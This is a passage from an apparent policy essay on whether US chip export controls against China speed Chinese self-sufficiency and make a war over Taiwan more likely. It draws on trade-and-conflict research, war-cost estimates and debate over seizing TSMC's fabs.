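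SMIC has moved beyond the 7-nanometre process that surprised Washington in 2023. In December 2025 TechInsights found that Huawei's newest phone processor was made with an improved SMIC process called N+3, which packs transistors more tightly than the older one but less tightly than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. TSMC began mass-producing 5-nanometre chips in 2020 and was starting to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips by the end of 2025.

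SMIC also seems to waste far more of what it makes. The yield of a process is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Hogan reports that estimates for SMIC's 7-nanometre phone chips in 2023 were both above and below 50 percent, while the industry norm was 90 percent or more. AI processors are harder to make because they are larger, and a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, with randomly scattered defects, a process that yields 50 percent will yield only 25 percent on chips twice as large. Designers can reduce the loss by building in spare circuits and switching off faulty ones. Press reports in early 2025 put the yield of Huawei's main AI processors at about 40 percent, twice the yield a year earlier.

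Huawei's output of AI chips is in dispute. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make no more than 200,000 that year. In September 2025, the press reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C processors in 2026. Some of the earlier chips were not really Chinese-made, since TSMC had unknowingly produced many of the dies (the bare pieces of silicon) for an intermediary. *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (Khalid 2026), an opinion article citing the journal American Affairs, says Huawei is now also building its own fabs in Shenzhen, which aim at commercial production at 7 nanometres, possibly in 2026.

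Chinese chips are nevertheless gaining share in the home market for AI processors. DIGITIMES's *中國AI晶片加速自主化 2026年本土方案比重望突破50%* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that they will pass 50 percent of the AI chips shipped in China in 2026. This share can rise even if Chinese production doesn't. If a country buys 100 chips, 20 of them home-made, and then loses access to 60 of the imported ones, its domestic share rises from 20 to 50 percent with no change in output. China's factories have expanded, so the increase reflects both higher production and the loss of imported chips.

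The supply of high-bandwidth memory may limit Huawei as much as SMIC does. Chinese companies stockpiled imported memory before the December 2024 rules, and Huawei said in September 2025 that its 2026 processors would use memory of its own design. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading maker of ordinary working memory, has also been trying to produce high-bandwidth memory. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), a Global Times article, reports that CXMT's revenue rose 613.2 percent from a year earlier to 118.71 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026. It attributes the industry's progress partly to American export controls. CXMT's chief executive instead cited new capacity, better yields and high prices caused by a worldwide memory shortage that began in 2025. The shortage would have greatly increased CXMT's revenue even without the controls.

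### The Chinese EUV machine

China still can't make EUV machines, but it is closer than most outsiders had assumed. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

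ASML needed about eighteen years to get from its first prototype, in 2001, to chips that customers could buy. Chinese engineers already know that the method works and roughly how, but they mostly can't buy the world's best mirrors and lasers, as ASML could. A machine that prints a few good chips is also far from one that runs day and night in a fab at a bearable cost, so producing the first chips in 2030 would not yet make China independent.

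Longer-range forecasts assume slower progress. *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) reports a projection that China will be 66 percent self-sufficient in advanced chips by 2035, which would still leave it importing or going without a third of the advanced chips it needs. Such projections are very uncertain. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the New York research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that under strict controls the American lead in installed computing power in 2030 could be seventeenfold or only fivefold, depending on how quickly Chinese chip production expands.

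### How controls both help and hurt Chinese suppliers

A fab manager who can buy from any supplier has little reason to try a new one's machine, because a bad tool can ruin months of work and the American or Japanese machine already has a track record. The new supplier therefore sells few machines, learns little from customers and stays behind. Subsidies can keep it in business, but they can't easily make chipmakers rely on its products.

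Export controls give Chinese suppliers customers they would otherwise lose to better foreign products. Chinese fabs that cannot buy an American etching machine have to work with a Chinese maker until its machine is good enough, and each machine sold pays for improvements to the next. Huawei has to work with SMIC in the same way, and companies that used to buy from Nvidia have to work with Huawei.

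The same controls also deprive Chinese suppliers of foreign parts and equipment they need. A Chinese toolmaker may depend on foreign valves, lasers or control electronics, and SMIC depends on foreign lithography. The October 2022 rules were already intended to cut Chinese toolmakers off from Western components, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*.

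Whether the controls have made China more self-sufficient depends on the product. Chinese firms already had workable machines for etching, cleaning and depositing films but mostly lacked customers, so the controls have probably helped them. In EUV lithography, they had no machine to sell. Demand alone doesn't produce one, though it does make a government more willing to fund the attempt. AI chips fall in between. Huawei has more willing customers than it can serve, because the controls on equipment and memory limit how much its suppliers can make.

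A Chinese company that loses an American supplier may turn to a Dutch or Japanese one rather than a Chinese one, which leaves it no more self-sufficient than before. Each time the allies close such a route, they make the controls more effective but also push the customer back toward a Chinese supplier.

### What happened to the companies on the lists

Economists have tried to isolate the effect of controls by comparing Chinese companies that the United States restricted with similar ones that it did not. This method, known as difference-in-differences, compares how the two groups changed over the same years. If their trends were parallel before the restrictions, the difference in how they changed afterwards is a reasonable estimate of the restrictions' effect.

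The most direct test of substitution is a New York Fed study, *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024). Crosignani, Han and colleagues started with 732 Chinese entities on the Entity List and two related lists, and found 92 of them in a database of supplier and customer relationships that runs to the third quarter of 2023. They followed the firms from three years before a listing to three years after.

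Listed firms ended more relationships with American suppliers and started more with Chinese ones. They added an estimated 49 to 60 percent more new Chinese suppliers a year than comparable unlisted firms. Their total number of suppliers hardly changed, but the Chinese share rose by about a third and the American share fell by about a quarter. The two groups had shown no sign of diverging before the listings.

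Crosignani and colleagues also found a gap in the controls. Revenues rose by roughly 14 to 17 percent at companies in allied countries that already sold to the listed firms. They cite ASML, whose machines Chinese customers kept buying for years until the Dutch government intervened.

After one of their customers was listed, American suppliers also dropped more of their unlisted Chinese customers and took on fewer new ones. (The study's text reports a 60 to 68 percent fall in new Chinese customers, but its coefficients imply about 40 percent.) Even unlisted Chinese firms therefore had a reason to look for suppliers at home.

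These results are good evidence that controls redirect purchases, but weaker evidence of self-sufficiency, because the database counts supplier relationships without measuring their value or quality. If a firm replaces a foreign supplier of advanced processors with two Chinese suppliers of cables, its share of Chinese suppliers rises in these data, but it is no better protected against controls. The study also covers all industries, not just semiconductors, and many of the listed firms are in telecommunications and transport.

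Investors expected Chinese suppliers to gain. Liu, Ruan and Zheng, in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, studied the share prices of 126 Chinese and 160 American suppliers to firms on the Entity List. In the roughly three weeks around the news of a listing, the Chinese suppliers' shares rose 3.48 percent more than would be expected from the market's overall movement, and the American suppliers' shares fell 2.93 percent.

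### Whether controls make Chinese firms more inventive

Buying from Chinese suppliers helps little in the long run if they can't match the products China has lost access to. Economists mostly use patents to measure whether suppliers can do this, and the results conflict.

Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found in *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper, that controls made the targeted companies less inventive. They identified 182 firms on the Entity List in a worldwide patent database and compared those listed from 2013 to 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sector that had similar patent histories. Listing reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9 percent, or by 14.0 percent after adjusting for quality, measured by how often later patents cited each one.

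This entire decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Listed firms without such partners filed no fewer patents, and by some measures filed more. Firms with the largest stocks of patents were also less affected. The damage therefore seems to have come from lost collaboration at least as much as from lost access to goods.

An older episode suggests the opposite. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses. It had drawn up a list of 77 product categories but removed 18 after industry comments and a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported products in the 59 restricted categories with firms that had imported only products in the 18 removed ones. The comparison is unusually good because officials had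 originally planned to restrict both groups of products.

The affected firms' imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent relative to their earlier average. Their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, so other countries evidently filled only part of the gap. The firms' spending on research and development rose by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. The effects appeared quickly and grew over the following years.

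The Chinese companies that supplied these firms responded even more strongly. Their patent applications in the restricted technologies rose by 361 percent, while their other patenting did not change significantly. The increase started from a low base, as the chance that a supplier applied for any such patent rose by only 4.4 percentage points. Still, it fits the autarky argument's prediction that restricting a product leads the companies best placed to replace it to do new work on it.

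The two studies can be reconciled because they examine restrictions of different breadth. A firm on the Entity List loses access to a wide range of American technology, and often its American research partners, whereas the 2007 rule restricted particular goods. Both studies also find more patenting among those who supply the affected firms or fields. Cao and colleagues report a modest rise in the fields whose technology the sanctioned fields use, and Liu, Ruan and Zheng find a rise among Chinese suppliers to firms on the Entity List.

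But Liu, Ruan and Zheng also find that the firms on the list became more innovative themselves, which contradicts what Cao and colleagues found about the same list. The 46 firms in their sample all trade on Chinese stock exchanges, so they may be larger and better able to cope. Their results also differ from the 2007 study on who does the innovating. State-owned companies led the response among suppliers and competitors in their data, while private importers led it in 2007. Perhaps the government has since taken over a task that it once left to the market. If so, the recent gains partly reflect state money, which tends to flow to the firms and products that Washington restricts.

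Patents are an uncertain guide to whether a fab can run without foreign tools. For years, Chinese officials rewarded firms for filing them, which encouraged weak ones. *Chinese Sputnik Moments?*, an NBER working paper by Lerner, Narain and colleagues (2026), somewhat reduces the worry about quality. It found that in technologies the US Defense Department considers critical, Chinese patenting rose without a fall in quality relative to American patents. Fewer than one in ten of the Chinese patents involved an inventor with American training or experience. If most inventors in these fields have no such ties, the loss of collaboration that Cao and colleagues found should do limited harm to China as a whole, however much it hurts particular companies.

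### Would the drive have come anyway?

None of these studies measures the effect of the October 2022 rules, which covered the whole country and so left no unrestricted Chinese chipmakers to compare with the restricted ones. The studies of single firms can also understate the effect of controls, because a company they treat as unaffected may start replacing its own suppliers after seeing Huawei lose access to its suppliers.

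How self-sufficient China would have become without the controls is a matter of judgement. There is a strong case that it intended to pursue self-sufficiency anyway. The target, the first state fund and SMIC's 7-nanometre chip all came before October 2022, and the first two came before ZTE and Huawei lost their suppliers. Hogan thinks the controls are "merely supercharging" a national effort already under way.

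China spent heavily on chips for years after 2014, but its largest technology companies kept buying from abroad because the foreign products were better. By 2023, Hogan reports, half to two thirds of the silicon in Huawei's new phones came from China, up from a third before. Beijing could have ordered companies to switch to Chinese suppliers without any American controls, as it now does with fab equipment. But such orders are expensive for the companies that have to obey them, and Beijing would have had less reason to give them if it had trusted its foreign suppliers. The controls therefore probably sped up the replacement of foreign suppliers, most of all in mature chips and ordinary equipment, although China already wanted to replace them.

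Even so, the controls may have held China back, because a country can make a larger share of its own chips and still have worse chips than it would otherwise have bought. Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a September CSIS report, that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Wessner wants the United States to combine narrower restrictions with steady investment in its own innovation. On that view, the length of the delay depends on the items that are hardest to replace, such as lithography, where Chinese substitutes have come most slowly.

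### What Beijing did when it could buy

If controls cause China's drive for self-sufficiency, relaxing them should weaken it. The United States has relaxed them twice for Nvidia's processors, and both times the Chinese government discouraged its own companies from buying the processors.

In July 2025 the Trump administration allowed sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy earlier rules. Later that month China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and officials then urged companies to avoid it. In September they told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. After Washington moved to allow sales of the much stronger H200, Chinese customs officers at first refused it entry in January 2026, but before the end of the month Beijing conditionally allowed a few large companies to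 buy some.

The companies wanted the imported chips, but Beijing seems to have been rationing them, allowing enough to keep its AI developers going but not so many that Huawei would lose its customers. *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026) cites market sources who said in July 2026 that China's AI giants were buying more domestic chips and that the government was still pressing them directly to do so. A proposed ban on using foreign foundries would go further.

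Selling China more chips can't keep it dependent on American computing power if Beijing limits what Chinese companies may buy. That weakens the case for more sales, which Nvidia's Jensen Huang has made most prominently. Rhodium Group describes that case as a bet that sales will keep China dependent and that tighter controls would only hasten its self-reliance. Rhodium Group thinks Beijing will probably keep pursuing self-reliance whichever way American policy goes.

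The controls may have mattered despite this episode. By 2025 Chinese officials had seen Washington cut off ZTE, Huawei and then the whole country, and had watched it ban the H20 in April and permit it again in July. They had good reason to keep domestic suppliers in business even when foreign chips were on sale, because the same administration or the next might cut off supply. The November 2026 rule on remote access, which came less than a year after the H200 decision, can only have strengthened that reason. If the controls have changed what Beijing expects, as Copeland's theory suggests they could, lifting them now would slow China's search for substitutes much less than never imposing them would have.

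## Does less dependence make war more likely?

The controls have probably made China somewhat more self-sufficient in chips. The autarky argument holds only if relying less on foreign chips also makes China more willing to fight.

*Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (McKinney, 2024) makes a version of this claim that doesn't depend on Chinese suppliers catching up. A war over Taiwan would cut China off from the island's chips. McKinney, who teaches at the US Air War College and co-wrote *Deterrence Gap*, argues that the more chips the United States has already denied China in peacetime, the smaller that shock will be, which leaves Washington with less to threaten. "Soon, nothing will be left to take away," McKinney and Harris had written earlier that year. They would have preferred to keep China importing Taiwanese chips, and afraid of losing them, for as long as possible.

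Suppose that imported chips are worth 20 to China, in the same invented units as before. Controls then block imports worth 12, and Chinese fabs replace 4 of that. China would now lose 8 instead of 20 in a war that stopped the remaining imports. Chinese production accounts for 4 of that 12-unit drop, and the other 8 is the value of chips that China already does without. L, the income China would lose by fighting, therefore falls even if Chinese fabs fail to replace the blocked chips.

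China still has a great deal of chip trade to lose, however. Chinese customs recorded about $385 billion of chip imports in 2024, more than the country spent on foreign crude oil and about 2 percent of its GDP. China re-exports many of those chips inside phones and computers, but the factories that assemble these products need them too. McKinney and Harris answer that China could replace most of the simpler chips, and more of them each year.

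China makes many of its substitutes on foreign machines, which complicates that answer. A phone factory that loses its chip supply stops when its stocks run out, perhaps within weeks or months. A fab that loses its foreign engineers and spare parts can probably run for longer before its output falls. Replacing imported chips with chips made on Dutch machines therefore delays much of the loss but doesn't prevent it. That delay could still make war more likely if Beijing expects the war to be short.

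### Whether trading partners fight less

Political scientists have spent decades testing whether countries that trade more fight less. Most of their studies record whether each pair of states had a militarised dispute in a given year. The term covers threats and shows of force as well as combat.

The best-known result linking trade to peace comes from John Oneal and Bruce Russett's *Triangulating Peace* (2001), which covered the years 1886 to 1992 and concentrated on pairs of states that were neighbours or included a major power. It measured dependence as trade with the partner divided by GDP, using the figure for the less dependent state, which has less to lose and so is freer to start a fight. When this figure was one standard deviation higher, the risk of a dispute was about 40 percent lower. For a pair with a 3 percent chance of a dispute each year, the lower risk would be 1.8 percent.

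Katherine Barbieri found the opposite in *Economic Interdependence* (1996), which covers 1870 to 1938. Pairs with extensive economic ties had more militarised disputes, though the ties had no detectable effect on whether the pairs went to war. The two results differ partly because Barbieri divided a state's trade with its partner by its total trade, while Oneal and Russett divided it by GDP. A closed economy whose foreign trade equals 10 percent of its GDP, half of it with one partner, scores 50 percent on Barbieri's measure and 5 percent on Oneal and Russett's. An open economy whose trade equals its whole GDP, a tenth of it with one partner, scores 10 percent on both. The closed economy is therefore the more dependent of the two on Barbieri's measure but the less dependent on Oneal and Russett's.

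*The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Erik Gartzke's study of pairs of states from 1950 to 1992, found that trade had no clear effect on conflict after accounting for how freely money can cross borders. Investors can pull their money out at the first sign of a crisis, so a government that makes a threat can lose capital well before any fighting. If Gartzke is right, China's exposure to foreign capital restrains it more than its purchases of chips do.

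In *Make Trade Not War?* (2008), Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig studied conflicts from 1950 to 2000. They found that more trade between two countries made war between them less likely, but more trade with third countries made it more likely, because a state with many other partners loses less when it fights one of them. They estimated that changes in world trade from 1970 to 2000 raised the risk of conflict between countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart by about a fifth. Of these results, this is the closest to the autarky argument, since a domestic supplier can replace a rival's goods just as a third country can.

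Newer studies also mostly link trade to less conflict. *Globalization & Conflict*, a summary of research by Quentin Gallea and Dominic Rohner, links greater openness to trade with less conflict in strategic locations such as those along major sea routes. But all these studies measure total trade. China's chip imports equal about 2 percent of its GDP, so even a large change in them would barely change the usual measures of dependence. Chips therefore matter little to the risk of war unless they affect it in a way that the volume of trade doesn't capture.

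### Cause, effect and the lack of great-power wars

A link between low trade and conflict doesn't prove that low trade causes conflict. Companies avoid markets where they expect trouble, and governments restrict sales to countries they distrust. Washington imposed the chip controls, for example, because it already saw China as a military rival. If such rivals later fight, trade will have fallen before the war even if the fall had no effect on the decision to fight.

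Trade may reduce conflict, and conflict may reduce trade, so researchers have tried to separate the two effects by estimating them together. In *Trade Still Follows the Flag* (2004), Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny found that conflict reduced trade, but they no longer found an effect of trade on conflict. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied in *Trade Does Promote Peace* (2010) that this effect returns once the equations properly account for size and distance. Large neighbouring countries trade a lot and also have more to quarrel about, which can hide any calming effect of trade. Most of the evidence still suggests that trade promotes peace, but the estimated size of the effect depends heavily on modelling choices like these.

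War also doesn't always end trade. CEPR, a network of economists, points out that trade between Russia and Ukraine fell after the 2014 conflict but continued. A leader who expects some trade to survive the fighting will set L below the full value of the two countries' trade.

The statistical studies may also be a poor guide to war between great powers. No two great powers have fought a sustained war since Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953. The studies contain thousands of observations, but most of the disputes in them are minor, and many involve states without nuclear weapons. Results from naval stand-offs between middle-sized countries may not apply to a decision to invade Taiwan.

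*The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig, 2025) instead uses a model of the United States and China, fitted to their actual trade. When a dispute arises in the model, each leader announces how much a war would cost their country, and the one who names the higher cost has to make a concession. Both therefore have reason to understate the cost, and if they understate it too much, the talks fail and war follows.

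In this model, the growth of trade from 1995 to 2020 raised the two countries' joint cost of war and so made peaceful settlements more likely. The growth of trade also shifted bargaining power towards China. In the mid-1990s, China in the model was making concessions worth 0.2 percent of American consumption to keep the peace, and by 2015 it was making none.

Higher American tariffs on Chinese goods reduce what the United States would lose in a war, and so reduce the concessions it must make to keep the peace. They also weaken both sides' reasons for restraint, and this effect is larger in Mayer and colleagues' main scenario. The researchers calculate that the best tariff for American consumers is 13 percent if one ignores the risk of war and 8 percent if one includes it. The difference disappears only when the chance of settling a dispute peacefully is below 60 percent, because limiting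 the damage from a likely war is then worth more than making it less likely.

The model assumes that leaders are more careful when a war would be more damaging, so it can estimate the size of this effect but can't confirm that it exists. It also examines tariffs on all Chinese goods, a much larger change to trade than the chip controls, and assumes that all third countries stay neutral.

### Goods that no conqueror can capture

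Pham and Scholten think the older studies measure the wrong thing, because restraint depends more on what two countries trade than on how much. They argue that a country exporting $10 billion of steel is more vulnerable than one exporting $1 billion of irreplaceable lithography optics, because buyers can get steel elsewhere. Similarly, Russia traded heavily with Europe before 2022, but it could redirect its energy exports, and that trade did not prevent the invasion of Ukraine.

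Goods made in many countries should also be harder to gain by force, since a captured fab would still need its foreign suppliers. Pham and Scholten call this network of suppliers a "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers locked their shields together. By their reasoning, trade in such goods should deter war more than ordinary trade does, because a state that fights loses access to them and cannot regain it by conquest.

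*Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), an article in the Review of International Political Economy, tests the idea by examining international crises and whether they escalated. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, a method for cases that are too few or too varied for ordinary statistics. The researcher first codes each case for its outcome and for the conditions that might matter, such as whether the two states shared complex supply chains. The researcher then groups cases with the same combination of conditions into one row of a table and checks how consistently the cases in each row had the same outcome. The table below is an invented example with two conditions.

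| Complex supply chains | Shared border | Crises | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 8 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 20 | 16 |
| No | No | 12 | 3 |

Of the 18 crises between states with complex supply chains, 17 did not escalate, whether or not the states shared a border. Complex supply chains alone are therefore enough to predict restraint, with 94 percent consistency. A shared border matters when states lack such supply chains, since 80 percent of those crises between neighbours escalated. The method can find such combinations, which is its main advantage over a regression that gives each condition one average effect.

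Pham and Scholten conclude that complex supply chains are "on the whole" pacifying, and that bringing production home can unintentionally harm peace. Their finding supports the autarky argument more directly than the older studies do, because it concerns the kind of trade the controls restrict.

The method doesn't estimate how much the risk of war would rise if, for example, China made another tenth of its own chips. Its results depend on how the researcher separates simple from complex trade, since reclassifying a few cases can change a whole row. An analysis of crises also leaves out pairs of states that never had one, so it will understate the effect of complex supply chains if they stop crises from starting. If states with deep ties enter a crisis only over something they care about intensely, the analysis may overstate or understate the effect.

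Other differences between the cases are harder to control for. Complex supply chains grew mostly from the 1980s onwards, and they mainly connect rich countries and their trading partners in East Asia. Many of these countries are allies or host American troops, so they might have avoided war anyway. The article adds a case study of the chip industry and relations among Taiwan, China and the United States. It shows how the mechanism might work, but it is also the case the theory is meant to explain, and nobody yet knows how it will end.

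McKinney's point about threats already carried out also counts against Pham and Scholten's theory. They hold that the testudo works as long as China needs ASML's machines and American software. But China already can't buy EUV machines in peacetime, so it would not lose access to them by attacking Taiwan. It can still get chip-design software, many Japanese chemicals, and parts and service for much of its older equipment. China would risk losing these supplies by fighting, more than the EUV machine that Pham and Scholten put at the centre of their argument.

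A single missing input can stop a fab, so self-sufficiency should weaken this restraint mostly once China can replace the last imported inputs. Pham and Scholten think the deterrent holds for now, and that it works better against a full-scale invasion than against a blockade or political pressure.

### How much of the cost of war is chips

In the most recent detailed estimate, Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts the first-year cost of a US-Chinese war over Taiwan at about $10.6 trillion, or 9.6 percent of world GDP. In this scenario, GDP falls by 11 percent in China, 6.6 percent in the United States, 23 percent in South Korea and 14.7 percent in Japan. Taiwan's 40 percent loss is an assumption based on other modern wars. The scenario excludes nuclear weapons and attacks on the American or Chinese mainland.

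The damage has three causes. A shortage of chips stops the factories that use them, sanctions and closed shipping lanes make trade collapse, and financial markets fall. Bloomberg Economics assumes that all trade between the United States and China stops, and that American allies and China put tariffs of 50 percent on each other's goods. It models the financial shock on the jump in market uncertainty after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

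China's own fabs would already reduce its losses in this scenario. Bloomberg Economics assumes that China would stop exporting chips during a war, which would take 32 percent of the world's capacity for older types of chip off the market but leave more for Chinese factories. Output outside China falls by 75 percent in advanced electronics and by 65 percent in other industries that use chips directly, compared with a shortfall of only 30 percent inside China. The autarky argument is therefore partly right, because Chinese industry would suffer less from the loss of chips than its competitors would.

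Bloomberg's previous estimate, from January 2024, put China's loss at 16.7 percent of GDP. The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, a reprint, calls missing semiconductors the biggest hit. The estimate for the United States hardly changed between the two versions. The assumptions did change, so China's drop from 16.7 to 11 percent can't be read simply as two years of progress towards self-sufficiency, which would have supported the autarky argument. According to The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 trillion cost of war over Taiwan*, the 2024 version gave China no access to advanced chips and assumed that output of advanced electronics would fall by 85 percent. In the newer version, China keeps its own production for itself.

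Bloomberg Economics counts only the larger of the chip shock and the trade shock in each industry, so the chip shock can't simply be subtracted from the 11 percent. Its share can still be roughly estimated. Industries that use chips directly produce 5.3 percent of world output. Suppose they produce 10 percent of China's, since China makes so many of the world's electronics and cars. A 30 percent fall in their output would then cost China 3 percent of GDP, a little over a quarter of the 11 percent. Steelmakers and other suppliers would also lose orders, which would raise the share.

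Making more chips at home would preserve less output than this suggests. If a Chinese laptop factory loses 30 percent of its chips and 40 percent of its customers, its output falls by 40 percent. Having all the chips it wants wouldn't change that, because it couldn't sell the extra laptops. Self-sufficiency in chips helps only where a factory would otherwise lose a larger share of its chips than of its customers.

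The other losses may also be larger than estimated. The estimate bases trade losses on lost exports, so it doesn't count what Chinese industry would lose without imported fuel. China buys more than 70 percent of its crude oil abroad, most of it by sea, and the US Navy could try to stop those shipments. Stockpiles, coal and electric cars would reduce these losses, but making more chips in China would not. In a 2023 study with the Atlantic Council, Rhodium Group estimated that the broadest G7 sanctions would put at least $3 trillion of trade and financial flows at immediate risk, not counting China's foreign reserves.

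In a conflict over Taiwan, chips would account for a larger share of the world's losses than of China's. Rhodium Group estimated in 2022 that a blockade of Taiwan would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, and that companies dependent on Taiwanese chips could lose up to $1.6 trillion of revenue a year. MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024) reports a higher 2024 estimate from Bloomberg of $5 trillion for a blockade, compared with about $10 trillion for a war. A blockade would disrupt less of China's other trade than a war would, so chips should make up a larger share of China's losses and replacing them should matter more. But China would still have most of its customers, and it could hope to end a blockade before the losses mounted.

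The controls imposed so far have probably removed only a small part of what China stands to lose in a war. McKinney and Harris cite a Barclays estimate that the October 2022 rules would take at least 0.6 percentage points off China's annual growth in the short term. A war can't take away output that China has already lost to the controls. If that loss is 0.6 percent of GDP, it is about one-eighteenth of a wartime loss of 11 percent. The share would be larger if the losses accumulated over several years.

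If chips made up a quarter of China's losses in the starting example, complete self-sufficiency in chips would lower L from 40 to 30, the same change as in the earlier table. China is far from that point. The effect on the decision for war is modest, and much smaller than that of a general break in trade.

First-year GDP may be a poor measure of what chips are worth to Beijing. Shipping and financial markets can recover within a year or two of a ceasefire, while new fabs take years to build and more years to run well. Chinese leaders might also care more about the processors that go into AI and military systems than about the laptops that make up more of GDP. Both points make chips more important, but they do not clearly favour the autarky argument, because China remains least self-sufficient in advanced processors.

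### Whether America would still defend Taiwan

China's expected losses also depend on whether the United States fights. Pham and Scholten argue that if Americans made enough chips at home to get through a crisis, they would be less willing to defend Taiwan. Their argument is about moving the whole supply chain to the United States, an effort Congress encouraged in 2022 with more than $50 billion for domestic chip production. They don't object to a TSMC fab in Arizona, since it would still rely on suppliers across many allied countries.

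Lyle Goldstein of Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that wants the United States to fight fewer wars, fears that the Arizona fabs will have the opposite effect. TSMC is investing $250 billion in ten American plants, and Goldstein (2026) warns in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that this could give Americans a large economic interest in protecting Taiwan and look like "a large bribe" to do so. He thinks that guarding TSMC's factories on the island cannot justify war with China.

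Both views could be right, but at different stages. TSMC still keeps its research and newest processes in Taiwan, so its Arizona plants depend on engineers there, and an attack on Taiwan would hurt those plants too. If they could run and improve without Taiwan, the American economy would have less to lose from Taiwan's fall, but that doesn't look close.

Dependence on Taiwanese chips also may not make the United States more willing to fight. The fabs would probably stop within days of an invasion, so fighting would not keep the chips coming. A president who needed the chips badly might prefer to let China win quickly and go on buying them. In 2023 Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, objected to destroying TSMC's fabs during an invasion because it would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney took this to mean that Americans would go on buying advanced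 chips from occupied Taiwan. If so, making those chips in the United States would remove one reason to let China win.

Domestic fabs would also make the United States better able to fight. McKinney and Harris note that its munitions stocks are too small for a major war and that it could not easily build more without Taiwanese chips. They expect that by about 2030 American fabs could make most of the chips the armed forces would need in an emergency. They count reshoring among the trends towards war, but their evidence suggests a mixed effect. Reshoring might give Washington less reason to defend Taiwan but a better chance of succeeding, and Beijing would have to weigh both.

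Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) argues that the loss of chips would harm the United States far less than a war between great powers. Bloomberg's estimates from that year support this comparison, with an American loss of 3.3 percent of GDP in a blockade and 6.7 percent in a war, before any nuclear escalation. The paper recommends that Washington ease tensions with Beijing while finding other sources of chips, and it warns that a larger American military effort could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

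But Washington has reasons to defend Taiwan that have nothing to do with chips. The island is a democracy, it lies in the chain of islands that limits China's access to the Pacific, and American allies would judge US promises by what happened to it. A new fab in Arizona won't change the minds of American leaders who care most about these reasons, or of those who share Goldstein's view of the war. Reshoring could influence a president whose views fall between the two. But Washington could pursue reshoring and export controls separately, so any harm reshoring does to deterrence shouldn't be counted against the controls.

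## Would China attack to seize Taiwan's chip factories?

Export controls could also make war more likely by making victory more valuable, if China's leaders see Taiwan's fabs as a source of chips they cannot buy. McKinney warns supporters of the controls about this. If Chinese firms fail to develop substitutes, he argues, taking Taiwan's chip industry by force could look like China's only way to get ahead in computing. The argument has four steps:

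1. China can neither buy the advanced chips it wants nor make enough of them.
2. The fabs that make such chips are in Taiwan, within reach of China's armed forces.
3. Captured fabs would go on producing chips for China.
4. China's leaders believe this and give it weight when they think about war.

If all four steps hold, B in the inequality rises. The second step is mostly a matter of geography. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said in 2021 that the United States was two generations ahead in chips but "110 miles away" from being perhaps two behind. The other three steps need evidence.

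Chinese companies lost some of their access to TSMC's advanced chipmaking in November 2026. Until then, some Chinese designers of AI chips could still use TSMC's 7-nanometre process, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). TSMC checked the computing power of certain designs itself and could accept those that the American limits didn't cover. The rule of 19 November stopped it from doing this for Chinese customers. TSMC now requires an American licence for affected orders at 16 nanometres and below. Chinese customers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips, provided these use no high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC also looks more closely at customers' owners and shipping routes, which makes it harder to order through a subsidiary in Europe or Japan.

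Taiwan may restrict sales further. Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Taiwan's government was considering controls on AI chip sales to all mainland customers as part of trade talks with Washington. China can still import some H200s under licence, and SMIC makes some AI chips for Huawei. So the first step holds for AI processors, which China can't get in the quantities it wants, but not for chips in general.

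### Who in China has talked of taking TSMC

The best-known statement comes from Chen Wenling, chief economist of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a government think tank in Beijing. On 30 May 2022, at a forum sponsored by Renmin University's Chongyang Institute, she said that China "must seize TSMC" if it faced sanctions like those on Russia. International media reported the remark a week later, including TechCentral in *China urged to seize TSMC if US ramps up sanctions* (2022).

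Chen was referring to sanctions on the scale of those that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The United States would probably impose such sanctions only after China had attacked Taiwan, so the remark could equally be about what to do during a war or a reason to start one. Chen also made it four months before the October 2022 controls. Chinascope's *China's Government Scholar*, an English account of the talk, begins with a different concern, that China could not allow TSMC to move to the United States. According to the technology site Fudzilla, Chen opened the talk by calling for better relations and describing a confrontation as "a disaster for mankind".

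McKinney describes Chen as a former director of the State Council's research office. That makes her better connected than most commentators, but her job is to advise, and no official is known to have repeated the proposal.

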